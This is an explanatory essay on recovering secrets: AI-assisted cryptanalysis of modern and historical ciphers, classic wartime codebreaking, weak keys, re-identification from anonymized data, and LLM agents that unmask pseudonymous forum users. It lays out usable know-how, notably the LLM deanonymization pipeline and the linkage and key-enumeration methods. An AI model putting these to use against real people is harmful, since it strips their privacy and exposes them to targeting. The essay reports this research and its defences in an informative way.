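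HAWK-256 was only a toy version. For HAWK-512, the attack lowers the security level from a target of 128 bits to at most 108, but recovering a key would still take too much computation to be practical. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no real system was at risk. The HAWK team can restore the intended security by doubling the size of the keys, but small keys were one of the scheme's advantages.

AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Claude made the best attack on seven rounds between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack still requires the owner of the key to encrypt about 2^105 (4 × 10^31) inputs of the attacker's choice, so nobody could carry it out, however fast their computer was.

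In early runs, Claude stopped after reporting that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher, and the researcher had to tell it several times to keep going. It then took about a week to find this attack. Two researchers spent nearly a month checking that the method was correct.

The improvement was much larger for LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^86 operations, far too many to run. Claude's attack on the same 13 rounds takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Because it recovers randomly chosen keys in practice, Anthropic could check it much more easily than the attack on AES.

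Jean-Philippe Aumasson, a cryptographer who helped design the hash function BLAKE3, expects the established symmetric ciphers to remain secure. His main reason, given in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), is that their designers deliberately leave no mathematical structure to exploit. BLAKE3 is a long sequence of simple operations on bits, mixed so that each kind disrupts the patterns that would make another kind easy to analyse. Public-key systems need structure because the public and private keys have to be mathematically related. Aumasson quotes his colleague Matthew Green, who compares designing a symmetric cipher to dragging a tractor into quicksand and then burying it under cement. Green thinks more intelligence will not do much to untangle the result.

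Another of Aumasson's reasons is that nearly all attacks on symmetric ciphers trace how differences in the input affect the output, and researchers have explored this approach for decades. He adds that cryptanalysis is partly experimental. Cryptanalysts often find a statistical bias by running the cipher many times, without understanding why it exists, so pure reasoning gives less of an advantage.

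The point about structure fits the results so far. Claude made far more progress against HAWK than against AES, and it found no attack on full AES. The claim that researchers have already looked thoroughly is harder to accept, because a 13-round attack on LEA went from infeasible to taking an hour. But LEA has been studied much less than AES, and its full 24 rounds are still unbroken. Aumasson was confident in every established scheme, including public-key ones. After the December warning, that broader claim looks much less likely to hold than the one about symmetric ciphers.

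Claude also found a way to exploit structure in lattice cryptography, the basis of several of NIST's post-quantum standards. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. In November, Anthropic presented a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts, assessed it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. For a lattice built from a fixed number of components of size *n*, the number of steps grows roughly as *n* to the power log *n*, far more slowly than exponentially.

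The attack is useless at the sizes people use. Against the smallest standard keys, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a scale CIRG called "galactic". Guessing the 256-bit secrets produced by ML-KEM, the main standard for exchanging keys, one by one would take less computation. The algorithm gains its advantage as *n* grows, but the standards keep *n* at 256 and get more security by adding components. CIRG expects better versions of the attack soon and does not know whether they will threaten real keys. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources.

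Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or in quantum attacks on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG took this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. Most evidence that a cipher is secure comes from failed attacks, which count for more when the attacker is better and when outsiders know how hard the attacker tried. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish which systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they had made.

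### Old ciphers that nobody had got round to

Historical ciphers have taken much less time to solve. In 1809 one of Napoleon's generals received a letter in cipher. Its two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters gave the positions of French and allied troops. The letter went unsolved for more than 200 years and ended up in an online academic archive. In 2026 Carter Church, an AI engineer who knew very little about codebreaking or the period, solved it in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026).

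The data had contained this fact all along. Church thought a person could have solved the letter by traditional methods within weeks, but historians had more important problems, so "many ciphers like this often sit unattended". He believed AI mostly adds persistence. Two centuries without a solution were poor evidence that the letter was unsolvable, because a neglected problem can easily look impossible.

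Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers and who checked Church's solution, told the news agency AFP that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. He expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data for them. If the surviving text is too short to single out one reading, a better model will not help, though another letter in the same cipher might. Other ciphers on the list may only need more skill than current models have. Until someone solves a cipher, it can be hard to know whether it lacks enough text or needs a better model.

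### Keys that are less random than they look

Keys can also be easier to find than you would expect from their length. If the software that generated a 256-bit key could produce only a few billion different keys, anyone who knows the software can list them.

In May 2008 the developers of Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, disclosed that a 2006 change to their code had removed almost all the randomness from the keys it generated. For a given type and length of key on a given kind of computer, only about 32,768 keys were possible, so keys of any length had only about 15 bits of entropy. The keys looked normal, and people around the world had used them to protect servers for nearly two years.

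Nadia Heninger, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found a different weakness in 2012 by collecting public keys from millions of machines on the internet. Some devices, such as routers and firewalls, generated their keys when first switched on, before they had gathered enough randomness, and different devices sometimes chose one of the same primes. Suppose one owner publishes 3,233 and another publishes 3,127. Someone with only one of these numbers has to factor it from scratch, but someone with both can find their common factor, 53, using Euclid's algorithm, which is almost instant even for 600-digit numbers. The researchers could calculate the private keys of about 64,000 machines, or 0.5% of the surveyed machines that used the web's standard encryption.

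The largest known loss from weak keys was at LuBian, a Chinese bitcoin mining pool. In August 2025 the blockchain-analysis firm Arkham reported that someone had taken 127,426 bitcoin from the pool in December 2020, when they were worth about $3.5 billion. LuBian's keys were of the usual length, but researchers concluded that its software had generated them from starting values of only 32 bits. An ordinary computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values. In October 2025 US prosecutors announced that the government held 127,271 bitcoin, which analysts traced to the same theft. The prosecutors did not explain whether the government had worked out the keys or got them from someone who had them.

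## How codebreakers got the information they lacked

Codebreakers have rarely worked from ciphertext alone. Most of their famous successes in the 20th century also needed a stolen document, a captured book, a careless operator or a good guess about what a message said. Often this help only saved work, because the intercepted messages already determined the answer, but sometimes it supplied a fact that codebreakers could never have worked out from the intercepts.

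### Enigma and the stolen key tables

Pressing a key on the German army's Enigma machine sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped some letters in pairs, and then through three wired wheels. A reflector sent it back by another route to light a lamp showing the enciphered letter. The right-hand wheel turned one step with each letter, so the substitution kept changing. In 1932 the Polish Cipher Bureau had plenty of intercepted messages and had bought a commercial Enigma, but it did not know the wiring of the army's wheels.

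The bureau gave the problem to Marian Rejewski, a 27-year-old mathematician, who started from the way German messages began. Every operator chose three letters as the setting for a message and enciphered them twice at the start of it, so the first and fourth letters of the message stood for the same unknown letter. On any one day, all the operators did this from the same starting position, so Rejewski could link letters across messages. *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher* (Rejewski, 1980) gives the example of the openings "dmq vbn", "von puy" and "puc fmq", whose first and fourth letters link d to v, v to p and p to f. About 80 messages from one day were enough to complete all these chains, as well as those for the second and fifth letters and for the third and sixth.

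At any given position Enigma swaps letters in pairs, so if typing a lights x, typing x lights a. Rejewski proved that the chains must therefore come in pairs of equal length, and that two chains of ten letters, for example, fit together in only ten ways. For the day he uses as an example, this leaves 20 × 27 × 13 = 7,020 possible sets of substitutions. He found the right set by guessing which letters lazy operators had chosen. According to *The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring*, the opening "syx scw" turned up five times on one day, and Rejewski guessed that the operators had chosen "aaa". A few more guesses, such as "bbb" and "kkk", eliminated the remaining alternatives.

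He now knew what the machine did to every letter at six successive positions. For the first position he could write

*A* = *SPNP*⁻¹*QPN*⁻¹*P*⁻¹*S*⁻¹

where *A* is the known substitution, *S* the plugboard, *N* the right-hand wheel and *Q* everything behind that wheel. *P* moves each letter one place along the alphabet, which accounts for the turning of the wheel, and the exponent −1 marks a step in reverse. The other five equations differ only in how far the wheel has turned. That made six equations with three unknowns, and Rejewski did not know whether they were enough.

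Hans-Thilo Schmidt, a civil servant in the German armed forces' cipher office, had been selling documents to French intelligence since 1931. French and British codebreakers looked at his early material and decided it was not enough to break the machine. In December 1932 the French gave the Poles tables of daily keys, which included the plugboard connections. Rejewski could now treat *S* as known, which left only two unknowns, and solve for *N*.

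At first this did not work. The equation above leaves out the wiring between the plugboard and the wheels, which on the commercial Enigma followed the order of the keyboard, starting QWERTZ. Rejewski assumed that the army's machine was the same, and lost so much time that the Poles "nearly broke off" the work. Then he correctly guessed that the wiring was in alphabetical order. There are about 4 × 10^26 ways to connect 26 letters to 26 contacts, so the guess could succeed only because a person had chosen a simple arrangement. The British codebreaker Dilly Knox was still struggling with the wiring when he met the Poles in July 1939, according to the BBC's *How Poles cracked Nazi Enigma secret*.

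Rejewski might have worked out the wiring without Schmidt's stolen tables. He later noted that the equations can also be solved with messages from two days that had the same wheel settings but different plugboard settings. There were 105,456 wheel settings, so by the logic of the birthday problem, such a pair should turn up after a little over a year. The work would have been long, and Rejewski claimed only that the method existed "at least in theory". If he was right, the intercepts already held enough information to determine the wiring, and the tables saved the Poles a great deal of time.

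The Poles knew how the machine worked but still had to find each day's key. The plugboard changes the letters in the chains but not their lengths, so the Poles built a device to measure those lengths for all 105,456 wheel settings and catalogued the results. They could then look up a day's pattern of lengths to find the wheel settings. This worked until September 1938, when the Germans stopped using a shared starting position.

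### Cribs and the bombe

Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, came to rely on cribs, which are guessed or known pieces of the original message. Weather stations and quiet outposts sent much the same words every day, so a codebreaker could often guess a phrase without knowing its exact position. Because Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, the codebreaker could slide the phrase along the ciphertext and reject any position where the same letter lined up in both. For a 20-letter crib, this test rules out more than half of the wrong positions.

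Alan Turing designed a machine, the bombe, to test wheel settings against the crib without trying the plugboard's 150 trillion arrangements one by one. Suppose the crib implies that E became R at one place, R became N at another and N became E at a third. For a given wheel setting, assume that the plugboard swaps E with A. The wheels' wiring then determines R's partner on the plugboard, which determines N's, which in turn determines E's. If E's partner isn't A, the assumption was false. If all 26 possible partners for E fail, the wheel setting is wrong. The bombe did this electrically, and could go through all 17,576 positions for one order of the wheels in about 20 minutes.

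When Bletchley had no crib, it sometimes had the Royal Air Force drop mines at a chosen place. The Germans would soon send a warning containing the map reference, which served as a crib. Operators also supplied cribs by accident. Mavis Lever, working on the Italian navy's Enigma, noticed a long message without a single L. She realised that the operator, probably told to send a dummy message, had just kept pressing L, so she knew the entire text.

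For a codebreaker who knows the wheels, an army Enigma key of 1941 had about 77 bits of entropy. If German is about as redundant as English, then by Shannon's unicity distance formula about 25 letters are enough to determine the key, so a crib mostly saved computation. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke MVUEH, an 82-letter army message from 10 July 1941, after every attempt since 2005 had failed. Weierud (2026) confirmed the solution in *The MVUEH Break* and described how the model found it. Carter Leffer, who ran the model, had only asked it to try the unbroken messages on Weierud's website. It picked this one and suspected that the text resembled that of another message from the same day, broken in 2017. It took the repeated place name ROSENOW ROSENOW from that earlier solution as a crib, then wrote its own Enigma simulator and bombe.

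Earlier attempts had failed because the published transcription contained several errors and the left-hand wheel, which rarely moves, had turned at the 72nd letter. The job took two days. In the translation on Leffer's website *MVUEH* (2026), the sender asks for a route of march and an immediate reply by radio.

### Ten months without the U-boat traffic

On 1 February 1942 the U-boats in the Atlantic switched to an Enigma with a fourth wheel. Bletchley already knew the wiring of that wheel, because a U-boat had used it by mistake in December. But the extra wheel multiplied the number of settings by 26, and the bombes were too slow. The Germans had also just replaced the codebook that U-boats used for weather reports, which had been Bletchley's best source of cribs. In the next ten months Bletchley broke the keys for only three days of traffic. Breaking the keys for one of those days took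 six bombes 17 days.

On 30 October British destroyers forced U-559 to the surface off the coast of Egypt. Two sailors from HMS Petard, Tony Fasson and Colin Grazier, swam across and passed books out of the sinking submarine until it went down with both of them inside. The books included the new weather codebook.

A U-boat turned its weather observations into a short string of letters with the codebook and enciphered the string on Enigma. German shore stations then rebroadcast the observations in another cipher, which Bletchley could read. With the codebook, the codebreakers could work out what the operator had typed, which gave them a crib. They also found that operators left the fourth wheel in a neutral position for these reports, so the machine behaved like the old three-wheel model, which the bombes could handle. The codebreakers then had to try only 26 positions of the fourth wheel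 on the ordinary messages. Decrypts began to reach the Admiralty on 13 December.

In 2006, volunteers who pooled their home computers broke two four-wheel Enigma messages from 1942 without a crib (a guessed piece of the plaintext). The messages therefore contained enough information to recover their keys. Nobody in 1942 had the computing power to do this, and the books captured from U-559 made up for that.

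### Machines that nobody had seen

The strongest cases for pure analysis are two machines that codebreakers reconstructed without a stolen manual or captured part. One was the Lorenz machine, which the German high command used for teleprinter messages. Bletchley knew almost nothing about it except that it turned each character into five bits and combined them with five bits of key from twelve wheels.

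On 30 August 1941 a German operator sent a message of nearly 4,000 characters, and the receiving station asked for it again. The operator put the machine back to the same setting, which the rules forbade, and retyped the message with small changes, such as shortening the word for "number". Both versions were enciphered with the same key, so John Tiltman could cancel it out, as with a one-time pad used twice. The two texts were nearly the same but offset by a few places, so each word he guessed in one helped him read the other. After ten days he had recovered both texts and, from them, the key. If the operator had retyped the message exactly, the two ciphertexts would have been identical and Tiltman would have learned nothing from the second.

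Bill Tutte, a young chemist turned mathematician, then had about 20,000 bits of key but didn't know what had produced them. He wrote out the first of the five streams in rows of various lengths and looked for repeats between adjacent rows. Rows of 574 gave more repeats than chance would. Since 574 is 14 × 41, he tried rows of 41, and the repeats became much clearer, so one wheel had 41 positions. By early 1942 he and his colleagues had worked out all twelve wheels. The wheels had 501 adjustable pins in total, so 20,000 bits were far more than enough to determine their pattern. The Germans could have prevented this by using a random tape as the key. Tiltman would still have read that message, but the key would have had no pattern for Tutte to find.

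An operator's error made the reconstruction possible, even though it contained no description of how the machine worked. Bletchley later relied less on mistakes. From 1944, its Colossus computers used statistical regularities in German text to find the settings of some of the wheels, without a repeated message or a crib.

The US Army's codebreakers had a similar success with Purple, the machine that Japan introduced in 1939 for its most secret diplomatic messages. They had to work out the mechanism from its output, which took about 18 months. The machine treated six letters separately from the other 20, as an older Japanese machine had done, and the team soon solved the six. In September 1940 Genevieve Grotjan spotted a repeating pattern among the 20. Leo Rosen had realized that switches from telephone exchanges could do what Purple did, and the team built a working copy without having seen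 the original.

Breaking Purple depended heavily on known text. Some embassies still had only the older machine, whose messages the Americans could already read, so Tokyo sometimes sent the same message on both machines. Japanese diplomats also cabled home the text of notes exchanged with the US State Department, and the department gave the codebreakers its own copies. Grotjan found her pattern by comparing such texts with the ciphertext. The Americans might have managed with less known text, but nobody reconstructed Purple from ciphertext alone.

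### Venona

Soviet diplomats and spies replaced each word with a four-digit number from a codebook and then enciphered the numbers with a one-time pad. In early 1942, with the German army near Moscow, the pads' manufacturer printed about 35,000 pages twice and bound the copies into different pads. In 1943 Richard Hallock, an archaeologist working for the US Army's codebreakers, compared the openings of about 10,000 Soviet trade messages on punched-card machines and found signs of the duplication.

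The clerks added the pad's digits without carrying. If the key is 7619, the code number 3142 becomes 0751, and 5820 becomes 2439. Subtracting the second result from the first, digit by digit without borrowing, gives 8322, which is also the difference between 3142 and 5820. The codebreakers still had to find two code numbers with that difference that made sense where they appeared, and they had to work out what the numbers meant. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, rebuilt much of the codebook from how its numbers were used, as one might learn a language from untranslated texts. In December 1946 he read part of a 1944 message that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb.

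According to Robert Louis Benson's history of the project for the NSA, the codebreakers could read at least part of 1.8% of the KGB's messages from 1942, 15% from 1943, 49% from 1944 and 1.5% from 1945. The share depended mainly on how many duplicate pages the Soviets had used and whether the Americans had copies of both messages, not on differences in the analysts' skill. The project continued until 1980 and produced just under 3,000 full or partial decrypts.

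If the Soviets used a one-time pad page only once, or if nobody intercepted the other message encrypted with it, no computer will ever recover the message, though the original text may still be in Moscow. One of the decrypted messages mentions a source on the atomic project with the cover name Fogel, whom American investigators never identified. He was revealed to be Russell McNutt, an engineer, in 2009, through notes that former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev had made in the agency's archives.

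### The water shortage at Midway

In May 1942 the US Navy's codebreakers at Pearl Harbor, led by Joseph Rochefort, knew the Japanese were preparing a major attack on a place they called "AF". The codebreakers could read perhaps only a tenth to a seventh of a typical message in the Japanese navy's main code. Rochefort was fairly sure from earlier uses of "AF" that it meant Midway, a small American base northwest of Hawaii, but some of his superiors in Washington thought the target was elsewhere. A Japanese officer had picked the two letters, and the location could not be worked out from them alone. The little context the codebreakers had recovered had not settled the argument.

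Rochefort's colleague Jasper Holmes knew that Midway depended on a plant for distilling sea water. At his suggestion, officers at Pearl Harbor told the base to send an unencrypted radio report that the plant had broken down. They sent this order by undersea cable, which the Japanese could not tap. A Japanese listening post picked up the radio report, and within a couple of days the Americans decoded a Japanese message saying that AF was short of fresh water.

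This was an experiment in which the Americans controlled one piece of text going into the Japanese code, so they knew what to look for when it came out. If AF had been anywhere else, a message about its water supply at that moment would have been an extraordinary coincidence. The experiment depended on nobody in the Japanese navy asking why a base would announce such a thing without enciphering it. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who was already inclined to believe Rochefort, had three aircraft carriers waiting near Midway when the Japanese arrived on 4 June. The Americans sank four Japanese carriers and lost one.

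### Kryptos and the clues outside the message

AI systems have recently solved several old ciphers using information from outside the ciphertext. Researchers had failed for decades to decipher five messages that the German agent Walter Koehler sent in February 1944. Eren Bozbulut, a 22-year-old security researcher, solved them in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra and other models, according to Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026). He had found a similar message in the US Coast Guard archives, and comparing the texts showed that the key came from passages in an 1893 Dutch prayer book.

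Another solution depended on the book in which the cipher appeared. Thomas Urquhart, a 17th-century Scottish writer, ended one of his works with a cipher of two lines of 32 numbers each. Jaff (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* that Claude Fable 5.1 solved it in 44 minutes in August. The model found that the cipher comes straight after 32 numbered passages and that Urquhart draws attention to the number. Earlier solvers had tried to solve it from the 64 numbers using standard methods, such as counting how often each one occurs.

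Kryptos, a copper sculpture by Jim Sanborn at the CIA's headquarters, has carried four enciphered passages since 1990. Solvers read three of them in the 1990s, partly by counting letters. According to Scientific American, the first two use a Vigenère cipher, a well-known type several centuries old. The fourth passage, K4, has 97 letters. Sanborn eventually revealed the plaintext for 24 of them, BERLIN CLOCK and EAST NORTHEAST, but nobody has been able to solve K4 even with these cribs.

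In September 2025 two journalists, Jarett Kobek and Richard Byrne, emailed Sanborn the full text. They had noticed in an auction listing that some of his papers were at the Smithsonian Institution. Scientific American's *A Solution to the CIA’s Kryptos Code Is Found after 35 Years* recounts that Byrne photographed the papers and Kobek realised that some taped-together scraps contained the answer. Sanborn had put the scraps in the archive by mistake while being treated for cancer. He had made them to show the CIA officials who commissioned the work that it contained nothing improper, according to Il Post's *Ora è una società di criptovalute a custodire la soluzione* (2026). Schneier (2025), in *Part Four of The Kryptos Sculpture*, credited "the power of research, not cryptanalysis".

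The two men have not published the text, and they did not find out how Sanborn enciphered it. Many enthusiasts regard the encipherment method as the real puzzle. "One thing is to have the words. It's another to have the method," said Elonka Dunin, who helps run one of the largest groups of Kryptos fans.

The investment firm Paradigm bought Sanborn's own explanation at the auction for nearly $1 million and decided not to look at the answer. According to Paradigm's *Project Kryptos*, Sanborn typed the text into a new computer, which sent only a digital fingerprint of it to an automatic checker, and the firm then wiped the machine. Anyone can now submit a guess for a dollar. In June 2026 Paradigm reported that attempts with AI had surged and that none had succeeded. Nobody seems to have announced a solution or a method between then and early December.

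The 97 letters may not be enough to determine the solution. At 3.2 bits of redundancy a letter, they can determine a method and key that together take up to about 310 bits to describe. That is more than enough for a standard cipher with a keyword, but Sanborn could have invented steps of his own, and the sculpture contains deliberate errors. If his method and key take more than 310 bits to describe, many different texts would fit the letters, and a solver would have to choose among them by paying Paradigm a dollar a guess.

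## Piecing secrets together from public fragments

People can sometimes work out a secret by combining published documents that are harmless individually, which intelligence officers call the mosaic effect. Suppose a laboratory publishes a staff list with room numbers, and a contractor publishes a notice of which projects use which rooms. Neither document shows who works on which project, but a reader can work it out by matching the room numbers. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the two documents jointly contained the answer.

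### From fragments to a name

Piecing a secret together from public fragments involves collecting them, linking the ones that concern the same thing, eliminating the candidates that don't fit, and checking what is left against new information. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts state agency gave researchers the hospital records of about 135,000 state employees and their relatives, with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid $20 for the voter roll of Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. Both files contained date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode, so she could link them. Six people on the roll had Weld's date of birth. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his postcode. The roll left out many residents, so another man could still have matched, but newspaper reports that Weld had collapsed in public in May 1996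 and gone to hospital provided a check on the match.

A few attributes can single out most people in a postcode because the numbers of possible values multiply. Two sexes and about 29,200 possible dates of birth over an 80-year span make 58,400 combinations. If all combinations are equally likely, a person in a postcode of 25,000 people shares their combination with an average of 25,000/58,400 = 0.43 others. The chance that nobody else there shares it is about e^−0.43, or 65%. In a postcode of 8,000 people, the chance is 87%.

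The same calculation can be done in bits. Singling out one of the 248 million Americans counted in 1990 takes 27.9 bits. Sex provides 1 bit, date of birth 14.8 and a postcode of 25,000 people 13.3, for a total of 29.1. That is only about one bit more than necessary, so many people still share all three attributes with someone else. Adding the bits also assumes that the attributes are independent. In a college town, where thousands of residents were born within a few years of each other, a date of birth provides fewer bits.

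Sweeney estimated in 2000 that these three attributes could single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle, a computer scientist, redid the calculation in 2006 and found a smaller majority, 61% using the 1990 census and 63% using the 2000 census. Golle's estimates are better, though people still quote the 87%.

### Rebuilding a database from its totals

Publishing only totals and averages doesn't necessarily keep individual figures secret. If ten employees earn $50,000 on average, and the nine who remain after one leaves earn $49,000 on average, the one who left earned $59,000.

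One defence is to make every published figure slightly wrong. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors must be for this to work. Suppose a hospital records a yes or a no for each of *n* patients and will report the number of yeses in any chosen group, with an error of at most *E*. An attacker asks about every possible group, then finds a list of yeses and noes whose counts are all within *E* of the hospital's answers. Some patients may be marked yes on this list when their true value is no. The true count for that group is zero, so the hospital's answer was at most *E*, and the list's count is at most 2*E*. Since the list marks everyone in the group yes, the group has at most 2*E* members. The same limit applies to patients wrongly marked no, so the list has at most 4*E* mistakes. With 10,000 patients and errors of up to 50, the attacker gets at least 98% right.

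Asking about every group would take 2^*n* questions, which is impractical. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that a computer can rebuild nearly the whole database from the answers to a manageable number of random questions, if the errors in those answers are well below √*n*, which is 100 for 10,000 patients.

The US Census Bureau tested whether its own published statistics could be used to recover people's confidential records. It had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census of 309 million people, roughly 500 per resident. Its researchers used some of the published tables to reconstruct a record for every resident, giving census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The record was exactly right for 46% of people, and for 71% if age could be off by a year. By linking the records to commercial databases, the researchers correctly identified 52 million people by name, 17%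 of the population.

The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Bureau had no control group. In their simulation, random guessing would have produced most of the matches, since plenty of blocks contain a 35-year-old woman. This was a fair criticism of the headline figures. In 2023 John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, and his colleagues answered it with a narrower result. Using 34 tables and sorting ages into 38 bands, they showed that an attacker could confirm from published data alone that every reconstructed record was correct in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. In those blocks, an attacker could infer with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours, and whose characteristics are therefore hard to guess.

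The main defence is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. It requires random noise in whatever a database owner publishes. If *D* and *D*′ are databases that differ in one person's record, and *M* is the publishing method, then for every set *S* of possible outputs

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any output by at most about 10.5%. For a simple count, the owner achieves this by adding noise that averages about 10 in either direction. This guarantee holds no matter how much computing power or other data an attacker has, but each further answer weakens it. After 100 such counts, the total ε can reach 10, which would allow one person's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 22,000.

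The Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, and many users complained that the figures for small places had become less reliable. Even so, the total ε for the tables used to draw voting districts was 19.61, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a published result by a factor of about 300 million. Real attacks may reveal far less than this limit allows, but the formal guarantee is very weak.

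### Anonymous accounts and language models

Until recently, automating this kind of linking required structured data. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could match anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, where both datasets were lists of films with scores. People who write under a pseudonym leave scattered remarks about their job, their town and their dog. An investigator could search these by hand, but that took too much work to do for most people.

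Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify the people behind online accounts. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, had a model remove names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent a summary of what remained. The agent, which could search the web, correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

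For larger numbers they built a pipeline that follows much the same steps as Sweeney's search. A model extracts identifying details from each person's posts, a search finds the most similar candidates, a stronger model reasons about which of them fits, and a confidence score determines whether to guess or abstain. They used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts:

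| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by similarity only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

So at 99% precision, most of the gain came from eliminating near misses. A larger pool of candidates gave limited protection. When the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68% to 55%.

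People were much easier to identify when they had written more. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' posts between a general film forum and more specialised ones, then tried to match the halves using film opinions alone. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. No model can narrow down a user's identity much from a single opinion about a popular film, because thousands of people share it.

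These recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Users who link to their LinkedIn page aren't being careful, and every person in these matching tests had a true match among the candidates, which a real searcher can't count on. The agent also tried to identify genuinely anonymous scientists from 33 partly redacted interviews. It named nine correctly, as far as the researchers could judge, named two wrongly, and refused or abstained on the rest.

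Lermen and colleagues think the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, but much more cheaply. So someone could already have worked out these identities, and pseudonymous users were relying on nobody making the effort, just as the historical ciphers stayed unsolved because nobody had got round to them.

Besides forum posts, US agencies can use location records, browsing histories and other personal data, which they buy from commercial brokers without a warrant. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which reportedly bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Older software linked these records through a shared identifier, such as a phone number. A language model can link them through what people wrote and how they wrote it, and an analyst can ask it open-ended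 questions, such as who is likely to attend a protest. The model will also name people when it is wrong. In one study that Just Security cites, five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%.

### Four cases of outsiders and state secrets

Governments' secrets are harder to check than a governor's hospital visit, but outsiders have reached several important ones.

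In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign physics journals and found that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared. He had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, and nobody abroad seemed to have responded. He concluded from this silence that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The articles were missing because the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded American journal editors in the summer of 1940 to send papers on fission to a committee, which held back the important ones.

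Flyorov could infer from the gap that there was something to hide, but not how far the Americans had got or which methods worked. Moscow already knew about the project and was asking its spies those same questions. In a message to New York dated 5 April 1942, it called a report of major American work on uranium accurate, if exaggerated, and asked how the Americans were separating the uranium and what stage the bomb research had reached. The message is in Vassiliev's notes from the KGB archives, in the Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated*. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flyorov's letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, though the letter often gets the credit for the Soviet bomb.

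Nine years later the CIA wanted to know what Soviet leaders could learn about American forces without spying. It hired a Yale historian, who recruited 15 colleagues from departments including classics and chemistry. They spent the summer of 1951 reading published material and produced 627 pages in 99 person-weeks. They listed the whereabouts of 251 army units and correctly identified the navy's first unit able to deliver an atomic bomb, which was officially secret. In *The Yale Report*, Sherman Kent recalls guessing after a quick look that the study was about 90% correct. President Truman soon told reporters that 95% of "our secret information" had appeared in newspapers and magazines. Most of the Yale group's material came from the armed forces themselves, which released it to attract recruits, reassure families and defend their budgets.

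The study did much worse on the number of atomic bombs. A physicist in the group estimated between 600 and 2,400, most likely about 1,500. The real number was 438, below even the low end of that range, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*. The estimate assumed 20 kilotons per bomb, or 30 megatons in all. The Department's table gives 35, so the total explosive power was about right, perhaps by luck. An official who reviewed the estimate some 20 years later found that the physicist had missed two public clues, one in a Canadian report on a Soviet spy ring and one in the Atomic Energy Commission's reports to Congress. Kent believed that an outsider with those clues and more expertise could have worked out the figure precisely. The CIA also commissioned a companion study of how American intentions would look from Moscow, which Kent calls a disappointment.

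Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the air force, used the stock market to work out which metal the new hydrogen bomb needed. Colleagues who knew would not tell him, so he looked up which companies produced the candidates, including lithium, beryllium and thorium, and followed their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's rose sharply. In January 1954 he circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and two days later RAND told him to withdraw it. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, repeated the exercise for the weeks around 1 March 1954, when the United States first tested a lithium-fuelled bomb. The company's shares rose 48% within three weeks of the test and returned 461% over the year.

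The evidence Alchian had at the time was weaker than in the legend. He remembered the share price going from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, collected the prices from newspapers of the time and found a rise of just over 20%. Perhaps Alchian was remembering the much bigger rise of 1954. The 1953 rise is statistically significant by the usual test if the comparison period ends in July, but not if it ends in June. The company's results could also explain it, since on 30 November the company reported revenue per share eight times the previous year's.

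He was right, but he could not have learned from the prices alone what the lithium was for. In 1952 *Popular Science* had already called it "the H Bomb metal", mainly because manufacturers could use it to make another ingredient. Newhard notes that the magazine presented its use in the bomb itself as pure speculation. Orders for either purpose would have raised the share price. Alchian also learned nothing about how the bomb worked.

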